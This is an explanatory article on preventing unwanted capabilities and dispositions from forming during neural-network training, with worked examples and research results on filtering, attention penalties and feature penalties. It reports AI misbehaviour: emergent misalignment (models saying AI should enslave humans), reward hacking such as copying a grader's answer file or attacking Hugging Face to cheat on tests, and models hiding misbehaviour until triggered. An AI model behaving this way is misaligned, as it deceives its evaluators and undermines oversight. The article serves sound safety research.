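# Preventing Undesired Internal Structures from Forming in Neural Networks as an Alignment Intervention

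## What it means to keep a structure from forming

A neural network acquires abilities and habits during training, some of which its developers do not want. Prevention means arranging training so that the part of the network behind an unwanted ability or habit never forms in the model people will use. Developers usually intervene later, by training the finished model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or trying to remove the unwanted knowledge from its weights. Most work on prevention concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend.

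The case for intervening early is that later remedies leave unwanted knowledge in the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal training and screening classifiers as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". A prompt that gets past those layers (a jailbreak) reaches the knowledge, and the developer has to retune the layers for every release. Publishing a model's weights makes the problem worse, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research in which safeguards added after the main training run consistently failed within several hundred steps of such further training, or fewer.

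### A network small enough to follow by hand

Suppose a network classifies photographs by whether they show a waterbird. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if the bird has webbed feet, and its second, x₂, is 1 if the background is water. Each input feeds one hidden unit through a weight, so the hidden units have the values a₁ = w₁x₁ and a₂ = w₂x₂, which are called activations. The output is y = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂, and computing it from the inputs is called a forward pass. With w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.2 and v₁ = v₂ = 1, a photograph of a duck on a lake gives activations of 0.5 and 0.2 and an output of 0.7.

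The right answer is 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and here it could be the squared error, (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Training then works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule of calculus to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The gradients are −0.6 for w₁ and w₂, −0.3 for v₁, and −0.12 for v₂. Moving each weight against its gradient, by a tenth of the gradient's size, raises the output to about 0.84 and cuts the loss to about 0.026. Training a real model repeats this step many times, over many examples.

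The training procedure doesn't specify whether the network should use the feet or the background. If every waterbird in the training photographs has water behind it, and no landbird does, training can end at a network that uses only the feet (v₁a₁ = 1 and v₂a₂ = 0), only the background, or any mixture of the two. All of these networks have zero loss, but the one that uses only the background will misclassify a duck photographed in a car park. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a network has the features it has because they lowered the loss, and that two features that lower it equally well are equally good by the training objective. This is called underspecification. A developer who wants a particular solution has to add something that the task leaves out.

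### Structures, and ways of reading them

An internal structure is a learned part of a network's computation that supports some behaviour. An example is the path through w₂ and v₂ in the bird network. In a language model, it may be an attention pattern (which earlier words a layer draws on), a feature, or a group of neurons.

A layer of a language model produces thousands of activations, but a concept rarely has a dedicated activation, so researchers look for directions instead. If z is the list of activations at some layer, a direction is a list v of the same length. The inner product ⟨z, v⟩ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to z strengthens or weakens the concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from z, often in the form ⟨z, v⟩ + b. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns, without labels,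 to rebuild z from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. Its units are called latents, and people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Fel's team used a sparse autoencoder on chest X-rays to pick out features that a classifier should not have relied on.

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the network uses it. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender in a way that a probe can easily detect, even though the model's score does not depend on gender. Sometimes a probe can no longer detect a concept, but the output still depends on it.

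Structures inside a model can support capabilities and dispositions, and a developer might want to prevent either. A capability is something the model knows or can do, whether or not it shows it. A disposition is what the model tends to do when it could behave in several ways. For example, a model may be capable of faking a test result, and it also has a disposition to do so if it tends to fake results when it could find an honest solution.

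Two dispositions have received most of the attention. One is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on something narrow. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, some stating that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a case as emergent misalignment only if the change is more than a loss of competence. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggest that the effect is brittle, since it shifted with seemingly minor properties of the training data.

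Reward hacking is earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 to extract certain identifiers from a long server log, and in one run the model found the grader's answer file and copied it. The rate of such exploits ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

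### Four models that fail the same virology exam

Suppose a developer wants a model that does not know virology. The finished model scores near chance on a set of virology questions, and the developer's virology probe detects nothing. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) sets the standard that such a model should lack the internal mechanisms for the task as well as perform badly at it. The test score cannot establish that the mechanisms are absent, because four different histories could produce the same score.

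| State of the virology structure | How the model got there | Later event that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| It never formed | The developer removed virology texts before training | Someone fine-tunes the model on virology, and it learns slowly, like a newcomer to the subject |
| It formed in parameters that are now gone | Training steered virology into a separate module, and the developer deleted the module | Someone restores the module, or fine-tuning brings virology back quickly because some of it had settled in the remaining parameters |
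| It is present but inactive | The developer trained the model to refuse, or tried to remove the knowledge after training | A jailbreak or a short fine-tuning run brings the answers back |
| Something else carries its function | The developer penalised a virology feature, and training moved the knowledge into another encoding | A new probe reads it, or questions in another form get correct answers |

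Researchers have deliberately brought about several of these events. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that excluded texts on dual-use biology (biology that serves both medicine and weapons). The models still resisted learning the excluded material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of biothreat-related text. But they answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a search tool can restore much of the behaviour without changing the weights.

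A model that never learned a topic can also still perform fairly well on it. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, a small model that had never trained on children's stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. To continue a story about a deadline, a model mostly needs to know how stories go. A model trained without virology will likewise get some virology right from general biology, so a developer would be wrong to expect it to score zero.

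Deleting knowledge from a model can have close to the same effect as never training on it. Roland's team trained an 800-million-parameter model with a removable virology module. After they deleted the module, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens recovered the missing knowledge about as poorly as it did in a model that had never been trained on the data. Deletion was not certain to work this well, because the general-purpose weights had also learned from the dual-use texts in about half of the updates. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in a production model.

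In the same test, a model whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training returned almost to the level of a model trained on everything. The technique had achieved suppression, which reduces a structure's activity but leaves the function recoverable. Recovery may not require an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their suppressed models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppression soon wore off. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could accidentally restore the virology knowledge.

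Fel and colleagues trained models against their own internal features and then checked whether the targeted concept remained. Sometimes it had moved to a different direction, and sometimes it survived in a nonlinear form that no linear probe could read. In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe found it. If a model has been trained against a probe, that probe's failure to detect a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

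Dispositions are harder to examine because there is no set list of things to test, and good behaviour in evaluations is only weak evidence that a disposition never formed. Some models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Domingues and colleagues point to interventions after which a model passes the usual evaluations for emergent misalignment but misbehaves when a trigger appears in its context. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a model that researchers had taught to reward hack took part in every simulated replica of recent unauthorised cyberattacks, yet ordinary behavioural evaluations gave little sign of a problem.

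### Where a developer can intervene

The most direct method is data filtering, which means leaving the examples that teach the unwanted structure out of the training data. In the bird network, removing every photograph with water in it makes x₂ always 0, so the gradient on w₂ is 0 and the background path never grows. But this also removes every waterbird. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the same worry about real models, where some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

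To filter data at full scale, O'Brien's team listed suspect terms and flagged any document that contained two or more of them. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version, used in the final phase, passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which let many of them back in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. It depends on accurate labels, because the model still learns from any document the filter misses. It is also inflexible, because a developer who wants one model with virology knowledge for a vetted laboratory and one without it for everyone else has to train two.

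Filtering also seems to work better on capabilities than on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic and harmful text, which did not reliably make models more robust and sometimes made them less robust. They hypothesize that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

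The other approaches keep the data and change how training uses it. A developer can penalise the structure by adding a term such as λa₂² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty breaks the tie between feet and background in favour of the feet. But if a₂ shrinks to a thousandth of its size while v₂ grows a thousandfold, the penalty nearly vanishes and the output still depends on the background as much as before.

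A developer can instead supply the unwanted contribution from outside during training. If something adds the missing 0.3 to the output, the error is zero, so the gradients are zero and no weights change. The developer removes the addition after training. It is difficult to supply only the unwanted part. In this example, the addition supplies the whole 0.3, so the network would not learn about feet either.

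A developer can instead confine the structure to the background path and then delete that path. To confine it, the developer blocks updates to w₁ and v₁ for chosen photographs, so that only the background path learns from those photographs. This approach is called localisation, and the usual technique for it is gradient routing.

### What would count as reliable

Prevention has to meet four conditions before anyone can call it reliable.

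1. The target supports the unwanted behaviour. If v₂ is 0, the bird network ignores its background unit, and a developer who keeps that unit from forming has prevented nothing of interest.

2. The function does not return by another route while the intervention is still in force. The tiny a₂ with the enormous v₂ is a return of this kind. The term for it is rerouting, and it includes a move to other features or layers as well as to another encoding.

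3. The function does not return cheaply after later training. Enough virology data will teach virology to any capable model, including one that has never met the subject, so a claim of resistance means little without the budget against which someone tested it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource: the biology texts in their attack belong to a collection of datasets and tests that cost its makers over $200,000.

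4. The cost to wanted abilities is tolerable. Roland and colleagues measure this as they measured the deadline stories, by how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same level. On general stories, their filtered models stood at 96% and their model with removable modules at 94%. Those figures concern the prediction of the next token. Whether a virology-free model is still as useful to a doctor or a biology teacher is a separate measurement, and the one that a developer would need before release.

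## Testing what depends on a structure before suppressing it

To prevent an unwanted behaviour, developers need to target a structure that the behaviour depends on. The obvious test is ablation, which means setting the structure's activations to zero in a finished model and checking whether the behaviour stops. This shows whether the finished model uses the structure, but not what training would have produced without it, which is what developers need to know if they plan to keep the structure from forming.

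Ablating a unit after training doesn't show whether the network could have learned the task without it. Suppose training left the bird network using only the background, so that v₂a₂ = 1 and v₁a₁ = 0. Ablating the background unit then takes the output from 1 to 0. But if the developer holds that unit at zero from the first training step, the network learns to use the feet, and the output still reaches 1.

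Ablation can also do damage by removing something that contributes nothing. If one unit adds 0.3 to the output and another subtracts 0.3, the pair has no net effect, but ablating the first lowers the output by 0.3. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) warn that a structure in a real model may stop being useful during training but stay so entangled with other parts that the model cannot easily recover from its removal. They also cite research on networks that needed class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of input, only briefly, early in training. Ablating those neurons at the end of training could fail to reveal that need.

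Comparing finished models doesn't establish what depends on a structure either. Across 25 training runs of the language model BERT, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between a grammar-related attention pattern and performance on a grammar test. They therefore suppressed the pattern during training and observed how this affected the model's grammatical ability.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

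BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words. For each word, each of its many attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the words in the passage and draws most of its information from the words with the most weight. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another may link it to its verb, "builds".

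Chen's team call this pattern syntactic attention structure. They measure it by picking the head that best tracks each grammatical relation and counting how often that head's strongest link joins a word to the word it depends on. In ordinary training, this score rose sharply as the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model got better at BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5.

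The order of events suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern, but something else could have produced both. To find out, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

L(x) = L₀(x) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- L₀(x) is the ordinary loss for guessing the hidden words in passage x.
- The sums run over every word xᵢ and, for each one, over the words xⱼ that depend on it grammatically, as "ugly" depends on "nests". An automatic parser supplied these links.
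- γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the largest weight from xᵢ to xⱼ in any head of any layer, plus the largest weight from xⱼ to xᵢ.
- λ sets the strength. A positive λ suppresses the structure, and a negative λ promotes it.

If the largest weight from "nests" to "ugly" is 0.6 and the largest in the other direction is 0.2, γ is 0.8. With λ = 0.001, the pair adds 0.0008 to the loss. A passage with 400 such pairs would add 0.32, compared with an ordinary loss of around 2.

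Because γ counts only the largest weight, a model could reduce the penalty by spreading a link thinly over many heads. The score for syntactic attention also uses only one head per relation, so it could miss a structure that survived in that form.

The researchers trained three models with different random seeds for each condition. They applied the penalty either throughout training or only until a chosen step, when they set λ to zero. In another condition, they promoted the structure throughout training.

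| Condition | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppression for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Permanent suppression reduced grammatical ability but did not eliminate it. At 100,000 steps, the ordinary models scored 0.24 above guessing and the suppressed models scored 0.17 above it. Training the suppressed models for another 200,000 steps lowered their loss but did not improve their grammar, although the exact later score is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.05.

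This is fairly good evidence that part of the ability depends on syntactic attention, or on something close to it. Chen's team accept that the penalty may have acted on a related structure, but they point out that the improvement in grammar followed the appearance of the attention pattern even when they changed its timing. Promoting the structure did not improve the grammar score much, leaving it at 0.74 at 100,000 steps, and made the loss far worse.

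Suppression also made the models' loss drop abruptly at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. The researchers attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies more on the general meaning of distant words than on local grammar. The suppressed models improved first at predicting words from long stretches of context, and only later from short ones. They also attended less to neighbouring words. For a while, they outperformed the ordinary models.

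Syntactic attention competes with another useful solution, and blocking it let the other solution develop earlier. Blocking one way of cheating on a task could likewise speed up the development of another, so it is worth checking what has replaced the blocked structure.

### When the penalty stops

The effect of temporary suppression depended on when it ended. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the attention pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. These models were slightly ahead at 100,000 steps, but by 300,000 steps the advantage was no longer significant. With longer suppression, the jump in syntactic attention came later and was smaller, until there was no clear jump. Once the alternative strategy was established, removing the penalty did not bring the structure back.

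Models did worst on loss, grammar and a set of language-understanding tasks when the penalty was removed during the transition to the alternative strategy. Models released later also lacked the attention pattern, but they performed better. To check whether late release simply left too little time to learn, Chen's team compared models exactly 50,000 steps after release and found the same overall trend.

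Stopping suppression too early can therefore be worse than doing nothing, because the structure may come back stronger. If suppression stops late, the structure can stay absent through tens of thousands of further steps of ordinary training. These experiments did not test the harder case, in which someone fine-tunes the model to bring the structure back.

### Suppression in autoregressive models

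Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tried similar penalties on autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it. They were studying how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times, since people read unexpected words more slowly. The fit improves early in training, then levels off or gets worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. They found that the fit usually peaks at about the time specialised attention heads appear.

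They considered syntactic heads and induction heads, which copy from earlier text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a passage and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway".

Their ablations were inconclusive. They switched off heads one at a time in five models, at five points in training, and measured the fit to four collections of reading data. In one 70-million-parameter model, switching off the heads that copied most strongly improved the fit the most, with a correlation of 0.7. But the direction of the effect generally differed between model families, and none of the 200 correlations stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests.

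They then trained two-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture on 10 billion tokens, keeping λ at 0.001 or 0.01 throughout. For syntactic heads, they adapted the BERT penalty. For induction heads, they generated repeating sequences of random tokens and penalised attention from each token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. Random sequences have no grammar or meaning, so this penalty targets copying fairly precisely.

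Syntactic attention rose briefly and then fell almost to zero under the weaker syntax penalty, and it hardly rose under the stronger one. The grammar score fell further with the stronger penalty, which supports the BERT result in another kind of model. The copying penalty kept copying attention close to zero and lowered a standard score for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

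When Aoyama and Wilcox suppressed syntactic attention, the fit to human reading times mostly improved. Suppressing copying gave mixed results. The fit got worse at both suppression strengths on one collection of reading data, and at the weaker strength on another. In many cases, the decline in fit late in training became smaller but did not disappear. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that other behaviours that normally develop after the transition, such as memorisation, may have developed anyway.

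Ablating the heads after they had formed had no consistent effect, but preventing them from forming often had one. One possible explanation is that the heads affect what the model learns next, which then worsens the fit. However, the models were very small and the penalty stayed on throughout, so the experiment does not replicate the findings about releasing the penalty.

### An ability that turned out not to depend on copying

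Researchers had suspected that many forms of in-context learning depend on induction heads, because the two appear at about the same time. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this in models with 1 billion parameters. They removed the incentive to copy, rather than penalising attention, by leaving out of the loss every token that a model could predict from an earlier repetition of the same pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

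The altered model's accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Only one of its attention heads ever scored above 80% on a measure of the induction pattern, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. But the altered model could still learn tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with their capitals. Across 34 such tasks, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered model 19.5%. When the examples never included the right answer, the altered model did better, averaging 22.1% to the ordinary model's 15.1%. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

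Aoyama and Wilcox measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss early and late in a passage. Şahin and colleagues found that a score of this kind mostly measures copying, so the lower score after suppressing copying is weak evidence that the models had lost other forms of in-context learning.

### Changing the data in place of the penalty

Researchers can also test for dependence and competition by changing the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, gave zero weight in the loss to tokens that strongly encouraged induction heads. In a 3-million-parameter model, this almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, across four seeds. It also altered the model's responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, and raised its loss on ordinary text.

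Removing only part of the incentive for a structure seems to delay it rather than prevent it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, identified the training examples that contributed most to induction heads, then blocked learning from these examples, up to 10% of the total, while the heads were forming. In models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, the heads formed later, but their scores eventually reached levels similar to those in normal training. Many of the remaining examples also reward copying, so training still favored the heads.

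Wang and Murfet also influenced which of two competing solutions a model learned. They trained small models to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that could be classified perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the counts of opening and closing brackets. With ordinary training, some models learned to check nesting and others learned to count. The researchers then added many strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets. Both rules reject these strings, yet all 100 models trained on the new data learned to count, because the strings made the nesting rule harder to represent without making counting harder. Another set of strings, meant to make counting harder, moved models towards nesting by making nesting easier instead, which shows that even in a toy problem an intervention can work for a reason its designers did not intend.

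Timing also matters when promoting a structure. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) quadrupled the weight of copying examples for 500 steps at different points in training a 3-million-parameter model. Induction heads normally formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight early in training delayed them or stopped stable heads from forming, while extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner. None of these later experiments suppressed a structure and then released it at different steps, so the evidence for the specific advice about release still comes only from BERT.

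### Planning a trial run

Before suppressing anything, a developer can train an ordinary small model, save it often, and record when the structure, the unwanted behaviour and the wanted abilities appear. Ablation is a reasonable way to find candidates if a training experiment follows. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a gentler form of ablation, replacing each head's output with its average, to find heads that lower the probability of a repeated name. In models of three sizes, the heads with the largest effect put 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention on the name's second occurrence. A search based only on strong attention could have missed some of them.

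The suppression run needs several seeds and at least one measure of the structure that the penalty doesn't use, in case the structure has moved. It also needs a control that disrupts training by the same amount without targeting the structure. For their control, Şahin's team excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, that model copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained without an incentive to copy. For the syntax penalty, a similar control would penalise attention between random pairs of words at similar distances.

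Suppression should start before the structure normally appears. The developer should find that point by measuring the structure, because step counts do not carry over from one training setup to another. Aoyama and Wilcox found that changing the batch size (the number of examples per update) shifted the transition. If the goal is prevention, the safest default on present evidence is to keep the penalty on until training ends. A developer who wants to stop earlier should wait until the loss and the competing solution have settled, then continue training without the penalty and check whether the structure returns.

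A developer has to test abilities separately to notice that a wanted one depends on the structure. At 300,000 steps, the suppressed BERT models scored 0.73 on language-understanding tasks and ordinary models scored 0.74, despite the large gap between them in grammar. In the copying experiment, accuracy on three sentence-level tasks fell from 39.2% to 9.4%, while the average over all 34 tasks barely changed. But when the answer could not appear in the examples, the altered model scored 18.1% on those three tasks and the ordinary model only 4.7%. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a loss of copying, and whether that matters depends on what the model is for. If suppressing the structure does reduce a wanted ability, a weaker penalty may only preserve more of the ability by leaving more of the structure, and the developer may need a narrower target.

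### From attention patterns to dispositions

Syntactic attention is unusually easy to target because a parser can mark every place where it should occur, a short formula measures it, and it appears at a consistent point in training. No parser can mark where a model is about to deceive someone, so a developer has to find internal features that influence the model's disposition to deceive, as researchers have done for emergent misalignment. Those features may capture only part of that disposition.

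Dispositions may also form differently from the structures in the experiments above, which began with random weights, before the structure existed. Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning a model that is already trained and may already contain much of what the bad behaviour depends on. A penalty at that stage may only limit how much the model uses an existing structure, so suppression is a more likely result than prevention.

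The largest model in these experiments had only 2.8 billion parameters, and a larger model probably has more ways to replace a blocked structure. Wang and Murfet propose using their method against structures that support power-seeking, but call such uses "prospective". Choosing the token weights for their induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the 3-million-parameter model, although they expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

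A developer can therefore use results on attention patterns to learn which mistakes to look for, such as lifting the suppression too early or failing to examine the strategy the model learns instead. Those results cannot establish that a disposition in a large model depends on a particular feature. To test that, the developer has to suppress the feature during the period when the disposition would normally form, in a model large enough to show it, and measure the disposition itself.

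## Adding a penalty on chosen internal features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched for internal features behind emergent misalignment and then penalised them during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad advice in a single domain, such as finance or health.

The goal was for the model to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious on other subjects. Few developers would want that result, but it is a strict test because a method that merely stopped the model from learning would fail.

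After one pass through the finance data (an epoch) without a penalty, 40% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

### Finding the latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu read the model's activations at layer 20 of 32, using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents. They narrowed these latents down to 20 in three stages, which required comparison with a misaligned model, the one they had fine-tuned on finance without a penalty.

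They first ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation in the original model from its average in the misaligned one. They kept the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. This adapts a method from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning.

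Increases and decreases in feature activity both matter when choosing what to penalize. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7–27% of autoencoder features shifted during fine-tuning. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and requests to bypass a model's restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers.

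A latent may shift without causing misalignment, perhaps because the model now writes in a different style. The second stage therefore tested causation by steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered the original model in the direction associated with misalignment by 0.7 times the typical length of its activation vector, and the misaligned model in the opposite direction by 0.4 times that length. If a latent controls misalignment, steering it should induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one.

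A latent's score is the number of percentage points by which steering raises the original model's misalignment plus the number by which it lowers the misaligned model's. Suppose steering along one latent raises the original model's misalignment from 0% to 15% and lowers the misaligned model's from 40% to 28%. Its score is 15 + 12 = 27 points. The researchers split the latents into those that had risen and those that had fallen, and kept the 40 highest-scoring from each group.

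Strong enough steering makes any model produce gibberish, which eliminates misaligned answers without repairing the model. To guard against this, the third stage tested each remaining latent at a range of strengths. The researchers measured each latent's effects at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the 20 best latents. For their main results, they discarded latents that could not both cause and repair misalignment, then ranked the rest by repair alone. This ranking differed little from the other one they tried.

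This procedure can only find features behind a failure that the developer has already produced. A developer who has never seen a model become deceptive in a particular way has no misaligned model to use in the comparison.

### The penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it again with an extra term in the loss. For a single token of a training answer, the total is:

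L = L₀ + λ [ Σ₊ max(0, zₖ − bₖ)² + Σ₋ max(0, bₖ − zₖ)² ]

- L₀ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss.
- zₖ is the activation of latent k in the model under training.
- bₖ is the activation of the same latent in a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the same text.
- Σ₊ runs over the chosen latents that rose in the misaligned model, and Σ₋ over those that fell.
- λ sets the strength.

During training, the penalty is an average over all the tokens in the answers.

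Suppose the two chosen latents are A, which rises with misalignment, and B, which falls with it. Latent A has a base value of 0.20 and is now at 0.23. Latent B has a base value of 0.60 and is now at 0.58. They have moved 0.03 and 0.02 in the wrong direction, and the squares of these distances, 0.0009 and 0.0004, add up to 0.0013. With λ = 1,000, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.0013 = 1.3. If the ordinary loss is 1.5, the total loss is 2.8.

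The gradient of the penalty is 2 × 1,000 × 0.03 = 60 for latent A and −40 for latent B, so training pushes A down and B up. If A had instead dropped to 0.10 and B had risen to 0.70, the penalty would be zero. The loss is one-sided because it does not penalize the chosen latents for moving away from misalignment. It also does not penalize any change in the other latents.

Because the original model already contains these features, the penalty can only stop fine-tuning from strengthening the ones that promote misalignment and weakening the ones that suppress it. The penalty directly affects only the weights up to layer 20, because the activations at that layer do not depend on later layers.

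### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two language-model judges rated each answer's misalignment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The judges labelled incoherent answers separately.

In the finance domain, a penalty strength of 1,000 cut misalignment from 40% to 21%, with almost no incoherence. A strength of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The model still gave bad financial advice across a wide range of strengths.

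The trade-off improved when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so that only the layers up to the penalty could learn. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to the level measured without a penalty. When all layers could learn, the later ones may have adapted to the penalty in ways that damaged the output.

The latents also worked outside the domain that produced them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the finance latents while fine-tuning on bad advice in six domains. At a penalty strength of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the rate of bad advice within the domain fell by about 4% of its original level. Latents chosen from a model trained on bad health advice also reduced misalignment when the training data was about finance. A developer may therefore not need a misaligned model for every new dataset, although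 these datasets are fairly similar because they all teach a model to give bad answers.

The researchers repeated the procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and again saw large reductions in misalignment. They also tried a set of 42 latents, which they describe as their best, but they report its reduction at a strength of 10,000 as 97% in one place and 95% in another.

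### Whether the choice of latents matters

As a control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 randomly chosen latents, and this did not reduce misalignment. The result is limited evidence that the choice of latents matters, because most latents hardly move during fine-tuning, so penalising random ones probably disrupts training much less than penalising the targeted ones.

Two other comparisons are more informative. When the researchers chose the 20 latents with the largest shifts and skipped the steering tests, misalignment fell only partly. When they kept the right latents but shuffled which ones the penalty held down and which it held up, the penalty was much less effective. Both results are good evidence that the reduction depends on which features the penalty constrains and in which direction.

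The disposition appears to depend on a group of latents rather than a single one, which makes it harder to know when the set of penalised latents is complete. As the researchers increased the set from 1 to 20 latents, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. However, penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had a weak effect.

### Penalising the output instead

A developer could skip the search for features and penalise any change in the model's output. The usual method, KL regularisation, adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the fine-tuned model's probability for each possible next token and q is the original model's.

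Suppose a customer asks where to put their savings. The original model gives "bonds" a probability of 0.9 and "crypto" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With a penalty strength of 0.1, this adds 0.051 to the loss. The penalty discourages both the change that the finance data is supposed to teach and any drift towards general malice.

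*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested KL regularisation at this strength on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It measured misaligned answers to general questions, which a defence should reduce, and bad answers within the training domain, which a defence should not change.

| Training data | General misalignment, no defence | General misalignment, KL | Bad answers in the domain, no defence | Bad answers in the domain, KL |
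|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is consistent. KL regularisation removed about nine-tenths of the general misalignment, but also a third to two-thirds of what the model was supposed to learn.

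The KL penalty reduced performance more on harmless tasks that departed further from the model's existing behavior. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while models trained with the KL penalty scored 1% or less. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. A company offering fine-tuning to customers might therefore find that most jobs work normally but a few unusual ones fail completely.

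Kaczér and colleagues also cite research in which misalignment spread after only a little further training without the KL penalty. The penalty may therefore protect a model only as long as everyone who trains the model keeps applying it.

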